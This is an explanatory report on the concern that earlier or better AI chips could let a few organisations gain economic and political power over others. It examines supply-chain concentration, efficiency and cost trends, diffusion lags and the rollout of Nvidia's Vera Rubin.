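# The concern that a few organisations controlling smarter and cheaper AI could leave others dependent on them

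## What the concern is, and the background it needs

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised computer chips, and a few companies design, make and own most of them. The concern is that if much better chips arrive sooner than expected and a few organisations get them first, those organisations could have AI that is both smarter and cheaper to run than anyone else's. Other businesses and governments might then come to depend on those organisations for AI they could not replace. The concern is partly about prices and profits, but more about power. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, borrows from the sociologist Max Weber to describe power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants even when others resist.

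Written out, the concern is a chain of six claims:

1. AI hardware improves faster than people expected.
2. The improvement makes AI cheaper to run and more capable.
3. A few organisations have the new hardware, and the AI that comes from it, before anyone else.
4. Others can neither catch up quickly nor do without what those organisations supply.
5. The organisations in front gain economic power: they set prices and terms and keep most of the gains.
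6. Their economic power becomes political power.

The concern is about *controllers*, which are organisations or governments that can decide who may use a chip, a data centre or a model, and on what terms. *Dependence* means relying on a supplier that the user cannot replace quickly and whose withdrawal would cause the user significant harm.

Any link in this chain can fail. Chips may improve at the pace everyone had planned for, or better chips may bring only small gains in what AI can do. Manufacturers may sell a new generation to dozens of buyers in the same quarter, and rivals may match the leaders' results within months. Competition among several leaders may hold prices down even if customers cannot do without the group as a whole. A rich company is also still subject to the law of the state where it is based. The links therefore need testing one at a time, in order, but a failure early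 in the chain does not settle the rest. Many countries already rent their AI from American companies, and this happened without any unexpected advance in hardware. Claims 4 to 6 would still need an answer even if chips never again improved faster than forecast.

### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Their design follows from the structure of a model, which is a very large network of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers, with a number, called a weight, on every connection. To process a sentence or a picture, the computer turns it into numbers and passes them through the layers, multiplying and adding in each one. Most of the calculations within a layer do not depend on one another, so a chip that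 does thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor that does them in turn.

Training is the process of finding good values for the weights. The computer runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, the heaviest stage of training takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to plan a trip or write a program. A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs money every time someone uses the model. An organisation with better chips can therefore build better models and run them for less money.

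*Compute* means the computing work available for both jobs. Analysts count it in operations or in chips weighted by speed. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI, estimates in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

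Compute matters this much because developers have repeatedly found that more of it gives better models. A larger network trained on more data makes fewer errors on many kinds of task, but it needs more computation. Since 2020, the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable ones at any given time, has grown about fivefold a year. By Epoch AI's figures, training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, while *price-performance*, or how much computing a dollar buys, has risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives roughly fivefold growth. The periods don't match exactly, so this is rough arithmetic, but it suggests that most of the extra compute came from spending more money. Price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over most new spending, so a claim that hardware is improving "faster than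 expected" has to mean faster than this.

AI progress has never depended on training compute alone. Developers also improve *algorithmic efficiency*, needing less compute to reach a given level of performance. A 2024 estimate cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gain at two- to sixfold a year. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 beats the older model on a range of tests. More recently, developers have made large gains by using more compute at inference, which lets a model work through many intermediate steps before it answers. Returns may also diminish, so that equal steps of progress keep requiring more money. The compute for the largest training runs cost about $500 million at the end of 2025, and is projected to cost $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

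These gains in efficiency ease the concern by letting more actors reach a given capability, but they also add to it by letting the richest actors get more capability for the same money.

### The layers of supply

Several separate industries are involved in bringing AI to its users. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon using extreme-ultraviolet light. Chip foundries, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, use those machines to make processors that Nvidia and others design. A packaging step joins each processor to stacks of very fast memory. Data-centre owners install the chips by the thousand and use them or rent them out. The largest owners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are called hyperscalers. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models in those data centres. Users reach the models through an app or a programming interface. If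 a developer has published a model's weights, users can also download this *open-weight model* and run it themselves.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put these layers on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) that competition authorities use. The index squares each supplier's share of a market, adds the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

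A market with a single supplier scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. American agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The table gives Akimitsu's values as of July 2026.

| Layer | What it contributes | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | Print the finest circuits | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
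| Advanced fabrication | Turns designs into silicon | Taiwan, 92% | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | Feeds data to the processor | One firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | Joins processor and memory | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| AI chips | Do the computing | One firm, 86% | not available |
| Cloud | Houses and rents out computers | Three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Models, by usage | Produce the answers | One firm, 19% | about 1,150 |

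Concentration rises from mild in the layers closest to the user to severe in those closest to the hardware. The two low figures may be misleading, though. The one for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many competing models, and people who like to switch models are the most likely to use it. The cloud figure counts revenue from all cloud infrastructure, so it only roughly indicates who holds the AI chips.

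*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a supplier's leverage over its customers depends not only on its share but also on what switching would cost them, how long they need to approve a replacement, how much stock they hold and how long a new factory takes to build. No single country or company holds every layer. The United States hosts leading chip designers and cloud companies but relies on Asia for fabrication, memory and packaging. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) calls this asymmetric interdependence, which seems right because every country and company depends on others, some much more heavily.

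### Three things that can be concentrated

People who argue about whether AI is "concentrated" often mean different things. The forum post *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates three kinds of concentration. Development is concentrated if few organisations build the leading models. Provision is concentrated if few companies host models and sell access to them, which need not be the case even when development is concentrated, since a handful of developers could license their models to hundreds of hosts. Control is concentrated if few people decide what the AI systems actually do. At one extreme, a president could give orders to all of them, and at the other, billions of customers could each set their own tasks. The post judged that development was becoming concentrated and provision was probably consolidating, while control remained fairly diffuse.

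Whether the market looks concentrated can also depend on whether one counts organisations or countries. Akimitsu computed the index for the organisations that produce frontier models and got about 490 for 2025, equivalent to some twenty equal firms. Grouping the same kind of data by country gave about 5,539 for the first part of 2026, equivalent to fewer than two equal countries. So a company looking for a supplier has many to choose from, but a government worried about foreign control has, in effect, only two countries to choose from. The 2025 sample defines "frontier" broadly, since it contains 164 models, and the 2026 figure is based on only 23.

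A commenter on the forum post objected that the three senses are linked, because whoever dominates development and hosting can cut users off, so users have control only as long as the host allows it. The post's author replied that Amazon could in principle take back the servers it rents out, but it depends on its customers' money and cannot use all that capacity itself, so in practice the customers decide what runs on them. Contracts and law could protect users further.

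The reply holds for ordinary commerce, but it is weaker when someone other than the host gives the order. In June 2026, an American export directive led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from every customer in the world, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The reply also assumes that the owner gains more from renting capacity out than from using it, so the security of users' control depends largely on how much the host needs them. That assumption has been true of servers, but it might not stay true of very capable AI. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) considers a company that keeps its best system entirely for itself.

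### Two kinds of diffusion

The word "diffusion" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that chips reach more owners or that AI capabilities reach more users, and either can happen without the other.

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period, mostly from Microsoft's own usage data. IT-Online reported that the worldwide share rose from 16.3 to 17.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, with 27.5 per cent in the richer countries of the Global North and 15.4 per cent in the South. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1 per cent. The United States ranked 21st with 31.3 per cent, although its companies run about two-thirds of the world's AI computing hubs, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*. Usage is therefore a poor guide to who holds the hardware. It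 is also a poor guide to the quality of what people use, because someone who tried a free chatbot once counts the same as a laboratory running the best model all day.

Access to chips can spread without access to the best capabilities. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* notes that companies other than the top developers own a lot of AI compute, but owning it does not give them the top developers' models or staff. Capabilities can also spread faster than chips, for example through *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so on its own it cannot put a follower ahead of the leading developer.

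Each kind of diffusion therefore has its own *diffusion lag*, the time between the first actor having something and others having it. A short lag for users gives them access sooner but may not make them less dependent. Stead and Hobbs list several routes to concentrated power, including one in which a developer makes its AI available to nearly everyone and still captures almost all of the economic benefit.

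### Who holds the concern, and who doubts it

Competition economists trace the concern to costs. Korinek and Vipra argue, in Akimitsu's summary, that economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent push the market for large models towards a few firms. The AI safety researcher Cotra fears that a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability once AI speeds up AI research, though she also describes today's top companies as very close and their products as fairly interchangeable. Governments outside the United States and China worry about relying on those two countries. In September 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for a "third way" in which countries such as India, Brazil and Canada would pool computing power and investment, GZERO Media reported.

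Some heads of AI companies say similar things. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told an interviewer in February 2026 that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident" (transcript in The Singju Post's *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei*, 2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella has warned against a world in which companies in every sector cede value to "a few models that eat everything they see" (quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of a small number of AI systems*). Both men have a stake in the issue, since Amodei leads one of the companies he is describing and Microsoft, as a large cloud provider, has reason to prefer models that customers can swap.

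Nadella is also optimistic. In January 2026 he expected AI to "diffuse faster" than earlier technologies and bring growth all around the world, as The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026) reported. The best-known statement of doubt is an internal Google memo, leaked in 2023, which said the leading developers had "no moat", meaning no lasting advantage to keep rivals out. If the memo was right, claim 4 is false and the argument that depends on it fails. Woodward and Rogoyski connect the memo with the open-weight models that Chinese companies now release. Akimitsu's doubt is narrower. He accepts that dangerous concentration exists, but thinks the public debate wrongly focuses on model developers, when the hard-to-replace suppliers are those making machines, packaging and refined minerals. His argument is compatible with claim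 4, but it would make these suppliers the controllers.

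## How better hardware makes AI both cheaper and more capable

Gains in efficiency help small developers catch up and help large ones move ahead, so it isn't clear whether better hardware narrows the gap between them. In a simple model from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025), a gain that everyone shares leaves the order of developers unchanged, while a gain that only the leaders have puts them further ahead.

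### From money to performance

Money buys compute at a certain price-performance, and compute buys performance at a certain algorithmic efficiency. Pilz and colleagues write these two steps as nested functions:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money invested in training, f_h turns dollars into operations, and f_a turns operations into performance, p. Both functions improve over time. Performance means something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word of a text. The model's real-world abilities are harder to predict and sometimes improve suddenly.

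The simplest version treats both steps as multiplication, with h for price-performance and a for algorithmic efficiency:

C = budget × h × a

C is *effective compute*, the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with an earlier, fixed set of methods. If h doubles and a triples, each dollar buys six times as much effective compute. Costs can fall steeply this way. In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy. In 2021, it cost about $5.

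Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of a fall in the cost of computing. The *access effect* is that the same performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. The *performance effect* is that the same spending buys more performance, for rich and poor actors alike. On a graph of performance against spending, better efficiency shifts the whole curve. The access effect is the horizontal distance between the old and new curves, and the performance effect is the vertical distance.

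Both ideas come from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), who asked the same question about data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*. They found that if machine learning needed fewer examples, companies with little data could enter new fields, but companies with a lot of data would improve too, and would often have more to gain. For example, a method that makes users 5 per cent more active is worth far more to a company with a billion users than to one with a thousand. Many people had expected data-rich companies to lose their advantage, which the paper found only partly right.

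### A worked example

Suppose one developer spends $1 billion on training and another spends $10 million, and efficiency then improves tenfold. The table shows what the training each budget can now buy would have cost at the old efficiency.

| Case | Larger developer | Smaller developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | $1 billion | $10 million | 100-fold |
| Both have the gain | $10 billion | $100 million | 100-fold |
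| Only the larger has it | $10 billion | $10 million | 1,000-fold |

If both developers have the gain, the smaller one can do what used to cost $100 million, but it is no closer to the larger one. If efficiency grows fourfold a year for both, the smaller developer reaches the larger one's starting level after about 3.3 years, since 4^3.3 is about 100. By then the larger developer, on an unchanged budget, has also advanced by a factor of 100.

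A hundredfold gap in compute is not a hundredfold gap in quality, however. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a standard scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L is the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and 1.7 is the part that no amount of compute removes. By this formula, a developer with a hundred times as much compute as another has roughly half as much removable loss. Each time both developers increase their compute tenfold, that ratio stays the same, but the absolute difference in loss shrinks by about 30 per cent.

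Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson model a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year and a "meek" developer who spends a constant $1,000. The difference in loss between their models widens at first and then closes, even though the ratio of their compute keeps growing. With the paper's numbers, the difference peaks a little over three years after $1,000 was enough for a leading model. Under an older scaling law with slower returns, it peaks after about ten years. If the difference widened for a decade, most of what people fear would have time to happen before it began to close.

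In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, later showed that the result depends on what one measures. They prove that any score with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, eventually converges, while scores without a limit often do not. They imagine two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right, so a better model hardly helps once accuracy is close to 100 per cent. The other wants to hand over the longest job the agent can finish alone, so she keeps benefiting from better models.

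Both engineers may be looking at the same pair of models. If a task has many independent steps, the length a model can manage at a fixed rate of success is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate per step. Cutting errors from 1 per cent to half a per cent makes little difference to a test score but doubles the length of task the model can manage. In the worked example, the larger developer's model could continue to handle tasks about twice as long as the smaller developer's could. This is a rough sketch, because real steps are not independent and training on next-word prediction is no longer the only source of progress. But employers who buy AI to do whole jobs are more like the second engineer, so convergence on tests is weak evidence that they could manage with a second-best supplier.

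### Thresholds, ceilings and contests

The value of a lead also depends on the task. Some products are useless until their performance reaches a *threshold*. A self-driving car, for example, could go from almost no customers when it needs rescuing every few kilometres to millions once it is slightly safer than a human driver. If an efficiency gain allows only the richest developer to reach the threshold, that developer has the market to itself until the access effect allows others to reach it, which could take up to 3.3 years in the worked example. New, higher thresholds can also appear, so a leader might hold one temporary monopoly after another.

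Other tasks have a *ceiling*. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and more compute adds almost nothing useful. Leaders who reach a ceiling stop gaining, while the access effect continues and everyone else catches up. Pilz and colleagues note that a ceiling can be practical as well as technical, as with a voice control that needs to recognise only a few commands and gains nothing from a larger vocabulary.

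In a *zero-sum contest*, a participant gains only by beating an opponent. A trading program that reacts slightly faster than its rivals can take all the profit from a brief mispricing. If all the programs speed up equally, the slower ones still lose because the ranking stays the same.

In chess, the value of a stronger program depends on the opponent. A cheap smartphone now plays well enough to beat a world champion, as Fogelson and colleagues point out, so people who only want to beat humans have not needed a better program for a long time. But when two programs play each other, the stronger one still tends to win. Similarly, a government may find a year-old model adequate for processing tax returns but dangerously weak for defending its networks against an attacker with a new one.

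### Dropping the model's assumptions

Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. They then drop each assumption, which shifts their conclusions in different directions.

The leading AI companies' budgets have grown rapidly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. For such companies, all three factors that determine effective compute are rising together. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the result down to a tenfold rise in effective compute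 each year.

If the larger developer in the example raised its budget 3.5-fold a year while the smaller one kept its budget fixed, the gap would grow from 100-fold to 350-fold after one year and about 1,200-fold after two. The smaller developer would still reach the larger's *starting* level in 3.3 years, because that depends only on its own budget and efficiency. Rising budgets at the larger developer therefore don't slow the spread of any particular capability, but they leave the smaller developer further behind the frontier. Some followers also raise their budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the gap in training compute between American and Chinese developers has grown, but not dramatically.

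**Equal access to efficiency.** The concern about hardware arises if only the larger developer has a better chip, because its h then rises and nobody else's does, as in the last row of the table. A mild form of this already exists. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and pay manufacturers to make them, while most other companies buy from Nvidia at a price that includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought Google 5.9 times as much computing as a dollar spent on an H100. For Amazon's Trainium2 the figure was 4.4, and for Nvidia's GB300 it was 2.3.

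Google therefore got about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as a buyer of the GB300. These are peak speeds from specification sheets, and real workloads can differ a lot. Part of the difference comes from Nvidia's margin rather than better engineering, and the difference would shrink for anyone who could buy Google's chips near cost. But for a rival who has to pay the margin, the effect on h is the same as if the whole difference came from engineering.

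Developers can also keep their algorithms secret. OpenAI described the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much such secrets improve models. They used a regression to separate the effects of compute, release date and developer on the test scores of 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score, though this difference appeared mainly in smaller models. Among the highest-scoring models, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance.

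That finding supports the concern's focus on hardware, because it suggests that a developer cannot stay at the frontier through clever methods alone. However, it rests mainly on one test of general knowledge and reasoning, and the data end soon after the release of the first "reasoning" models, which work through many steps before answering. Mertens and colleagues also found that models from a single company could differ 41-fold in efficiency, so a good part of what looks like a company secret may be luck or a choice to specialise.

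Even a method that everyone knows can help some developers more than others. Most language models today use a design called the Transformer, which replaced an older one, the LSTM. In the experiments of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of quality and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The Transformer was public, but developers who could afford larger training runs gained more from it. If a new method were worth a factor of 10 to the smaller developer in the example and 30 to the larger, the gap would grow from 100-fold to 300-fold without any secrecy. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* takes this evidence seriously but warns that the experiments were tiny, and that applying them to real models means extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude.

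Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways developers with less compute can try to compete with the leaders: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and distilling the leaders' models. Inventing methods takes many experiments, which favours whoever has more compute. Copying helps the leaders too, since they also read everyone else's papers. Only distillation clearly favours the follower, and Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The leaders can also limit distillation by keeping their best models private.

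The third assumption is the least realistic, since almost nobody who uses AI has trained a model. A business can rent a leading model, or download an open-weight one that is usually somewhat behind, and soon have a capability it could never have afforded to build. The hundredfold gap in training budgets then hardly matters to the user.

It is also easier to catch up in running models than in training them. Under the standard recipe, a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute to train. But if the cost of inference falls tenfold, a user with a fixed budget can run that larger model straight away, because someone else has paid for the training. Gundlach and colleagues calculate in *Meek Models* that users with a fixed running budget catch up much sooner than developers with a fixed training budget.

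Renting out a model spreads capability fastest, but it also makes users dependent on the developer, which can raise the price, restrict the model's use or withdraw it. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can do none of these things to the copies people already have.

### How fast costs are falling

Estimates of these trends vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Those for hardware are the firmest. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improves by a factor of 1.5 each year, with a range of only 1.4 to 1.7. New chips cost more, but their speed has risen much more than their price. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast.

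Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to estimate, because developers seldom disclose how much compute they used. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models, for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of "maybe ~4x/year" by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Epoch AI includes the later stages of training and estimates a gain of about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold.

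A high estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk. The paper tracks the least compute any model has needed to match a given score. This rate includes gains by followers who copy or distil, so it is a better measure of how quickly others can catch up than of how quickly the frontier moves.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful source on the price of running a model. It combines old price lists with records of how much text each model read and wrote during a test to calculate the cost of reaching a given score between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but those were prices per token, the small chunk of text by which developers bill. Newer models often use many more tokens to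 answer the same question, so the price per answer fell more slowly.

| What changes | Factor per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar of AI chips | 1.5 | Epoch AI |
| Pretraining efficiency | 2.7 | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
| Training efficiency, all stages | about 10 (2 to 50) | Epoch AI |
| Fall in price for a fixed score, graduate-level science | 5.3 | Gundlach and colleagues |
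| Fall in price for a fixed score, competition mathematics | 11.7 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| *Rise* in price of running the best model on a test | 3 to 18 | Gundlach and colleagues |

A fixed level of capability gets cheaper very quickly, but the best available model gets more expensive to use because it is larger and reasons for longer. On the science test, about half of the apparent progress came with higher spending per question. If this continues, only users with large budgets will be able to afford the newest capability, while those with small budgets will get last year's at a low price. The fall in price at a fixed score may also slow. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* suggests that very small models probably cannot be good general agents however well developers distil them, and that distilled models do better on tests than in practice.

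*The Price of Progress* also separates hardware from software. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. On the science test, the price of open-weight performance fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by about 1.4 for cheaper hardware leaves 3.2 for software, which here includes better training data. Prices for all models together fell slightly faster, 5.3-fold, and the paper attributes the difference to shrinking profit margins. In proportional terms, hardware accounts for about a fifth of the fall, software for 70 per cent and margins for the rest. On the mathematics test, hardware accounts for about 15 per cent, software for about half and margins for more than a third. The balance is similar in training, where hardware accounts for a little under 30 per cent of the gain if the 1.5 for chips is set against the 2.7 for pretraining,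 and 15 per cent if it is set against Epoch AI's tenfold.

These shares may understate hardware's contribution. The factor of 1.4 is a long-run average, but Epoch AI found that chips bought in 2025 gave 91 per cent more computing per dollar than those bought in 2024. If that improvement had passed fully into prices, hardware would account for nearly two-fifths of the fall on the science test, but it can't have done so while older chips were still in use. Counting operations also misses improvements in memory and in the links between chips, which matter a great deal for inference. By Epoch AI's count, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

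The shares of AI progress that come from hardware and software are not independent. If the best methods help only at large scale, some apparent software progress is really the result of having more hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until the developer has enough compute to exploit them.

If only hardware improved, at 1.5-fold a year, the smaller developer in the example would need more than eleven years to reach the larger's starting level, instead of 3.3. Software accounts for most of that difference, and it keeps improving for developers with ordinary chips. The advantage of exclusive hardware can be roughly estimated by comparing two developers with equal budgets, one of which has a chip with ten times the price-performance. If overall efficiency grows fourfold a year for both, the one without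 the chip reaches its rival's present level in about 20 months. An advantage of 2.5-fold, like Google's over buyers of Nvidia's chips, is worth about eight months. The leading developer stays ahead for longer if it alone can also buy the next generation of chips.

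## Who gets early hardware first, and for how long

A better chip keeps its first user ahead only until rivals can use it too. How long that takes depends on why hardware improved faster than expected. A chipmaker could deliver its next conventional generation ahead of schedule, or a company could build a better chip and keep it for itself. AI systems could start designing chips, or someone could develop a very different device that learns at a fraction of today's cost. Some of these are much closer to happening than others, and some would be easier to keep from rivals.

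### Where each kind of early hardware stands

Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation that follows Blackwell, is the best recent test of a conventional chip. In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it was in "full production". Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's 'Revolutionary' Rubin AI Chips Enter Full Production Well Ahead of Schedule*, took this to mean that Nvidia was ahead of schedule after three years of development. But according to insideHPC's *NVIDIA Releases Details on Next-Gen Vera Rubin AI Platform* (2026), Huang still put availability in the second half of the year, as originally planned. Nvidia announced production again in March and around the start of June, as GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* pointed out. The first racks sold to customers shipped in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin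 systems in Q3*. That was on schedule, seven months after Nvidia first announced full production.

New hardware generations can also be delayed. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, described rumours that a later rack design, Kyber, had been pushed back from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia said its roadmap was intact but did not address the rumours.

Microsoft was the first to deploy commercial Vera Rubin racks. On 26 August Nvidia (2026) listed racks running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius. Some of these may have been test units, but if paid shipments began in August, Microsoft's head start was under four weeks. Every hyperscaler had already placed orders. TNW's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production* reports that Huang had named Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Oracle as early recipients, and in July Nvidia announced that the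 European developer Mistral would get thousands of the new GPUs.

Nvidia claims the new hardware offers up to four times the training performance of Blackwell, ten times the inference per watt and a tenth of the cost per token. These are Nvidia's best-case figures, and TNW noted when the company presented them in mid-2026 that no third party had checked them.

Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Vera Rubin sales in the first quarter at $20 billion. Reserving that output for one customer would have been expensive, because Nvidia would have had to turn the others away and the favoured customer would have had to make up for the lost business. Nvidia's forecast for the same quarter assumed no sales of data-centre computing to China. How long Chinese companies wait depends more on governments than on production speed, and nobody can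 say when the wait will end.

Google is better placed to keep a chip for itself because it designs its own TPUs, but it rents them out, even to a competitor. The *'AI hardware' directory* kept by the writer Gwern lists a 2025 announcement by Anthropic about expanding its use of Google's chips to around a million TPUs. Google's advantage therefore comes less from exclusive use than from its lower costs, described in the previous section, and its power to decide how many chips others get and at what price. This advantage can last for years, unlike a head start of a few weeks.

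The argument about chips designed entirely by AI is still mainly theoretical. AI already helps engineers with parts of the work, and researchers had adapted language models to chip design by 2023. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, predicts that full automation will come later for chips than for AI software. Experienced engineers teach much of the knowledge to newer ones inside companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so AI developers have little data to train on. The tasks are also more varied than in AI software, and engineers have to test many of their ideas on physical hardware. An AI developer with an excellent design would still need a foundry to make the chip.

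Analog, compute-in-memory and neuromorphic chips are the furthest from use in data centres. Analog chips represent numbers as continuous voltages or currents instead of ones and zeros. *Compute-in-memory* chips do arithmetic where they store a model's weights. *Neuromorphic*, or brain-inspired, chips often combine these ideas with units that signal only occasionally, as nerve cells do. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) reviews the main examples. IBM and Intel have research chips, and SpiNNcloud Systems sells one called SpiNNaker2. Most such chips only run models already trained on GPUs or other ordinary hardware, so none of them yet offers the cheap training that would disrupt the market.

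### Hardware overhang

How suddenly a new chip matters depends on whether the software to use it already exists. The usual term is "hardware overhang", which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as already having enough computers to run many powerful AI systems when someone develops the software. The owner of the first such system can immediately run many copies. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes a closely related case, in which a new algorithm uses existing computers far more efficiently than earlier algorithms did.

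In both definitions, the hardware exists before the software that can make full use of it. The concern about early chips involves the reverse, in which good models already exist before a sudden gain in hardware. Their owner can immediately use the new hardware to run more copies, let each copy reason for longer, or offer the same service for less. A better model takes longer because it has to be trained, which Forethought estimates takes about three months.

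Early access to a new chip only gives an immediate advantage if the chip can run existing software. A new Nvidia generation mostly can, after some preparation, but brain-inspired chips mostly can't. According to Katti and colleagues, networks that communicate in spikes are still hard to train and program, and the tools for this are immature. The most radical hardware would therefore give its first owner the least immediate advantage, unless that owner had also been developing the software in secret.

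### From design to use

Some of the delays between a chip's design and a working data centre slow the first holder, some protect it from rivals, and several do both. Nvidia's Rubin took about three years to design. Nvidia sent samples to selected customers in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*, and those customers then had to test the system and prepare their own software and equipment. Design and testing slow the first holder too, because nobody can do much with the chip until they are finished. After that, the time they take protects the holder from rivals that have to develop an equivalent chip from scratch, but gives less protection against rivals that can buy the chip and skip most of the wait.

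Next, a manufacturer has to fit the new technology into its factories, which Forethought expects to take months. The wait depends on what has changed. A foundry can often start printing a new design straight away, but it can't use a better lithography machine from ASML until the machine has been built and installed.

Manufacturing a stock of chips takes many more months. In *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'*, a report for the Korean outlet iNews24, Park (박, 2026) put shipments of Vera Rubin at over 1,000 racks a month in December, the fastest ramp in Nvidia's history. At 72 GPUs per rack, 1,000 racks hold 72,000 GPUs. Press reports in 2025 said that OpenAI's first Stargate site would hold up to 400,000 Nvidia chips. At 72,000 GPUs a month, filling a site of that size with Rubin GPUs would take the world's entire supply for about five and a half months. Each GPU also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth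 memory, or 576,000 stacks a month in total, so Nvidia cannot increase production unless its memory suppliers do too.

This delay stops a first holder from quickly turning a head start into a huge fleet. But it protects a holder that has already reserved the output, because everyone else has to wait. According to Shilov, Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November 2026. A newcomer with a better design would find much of the supply chain already booked.

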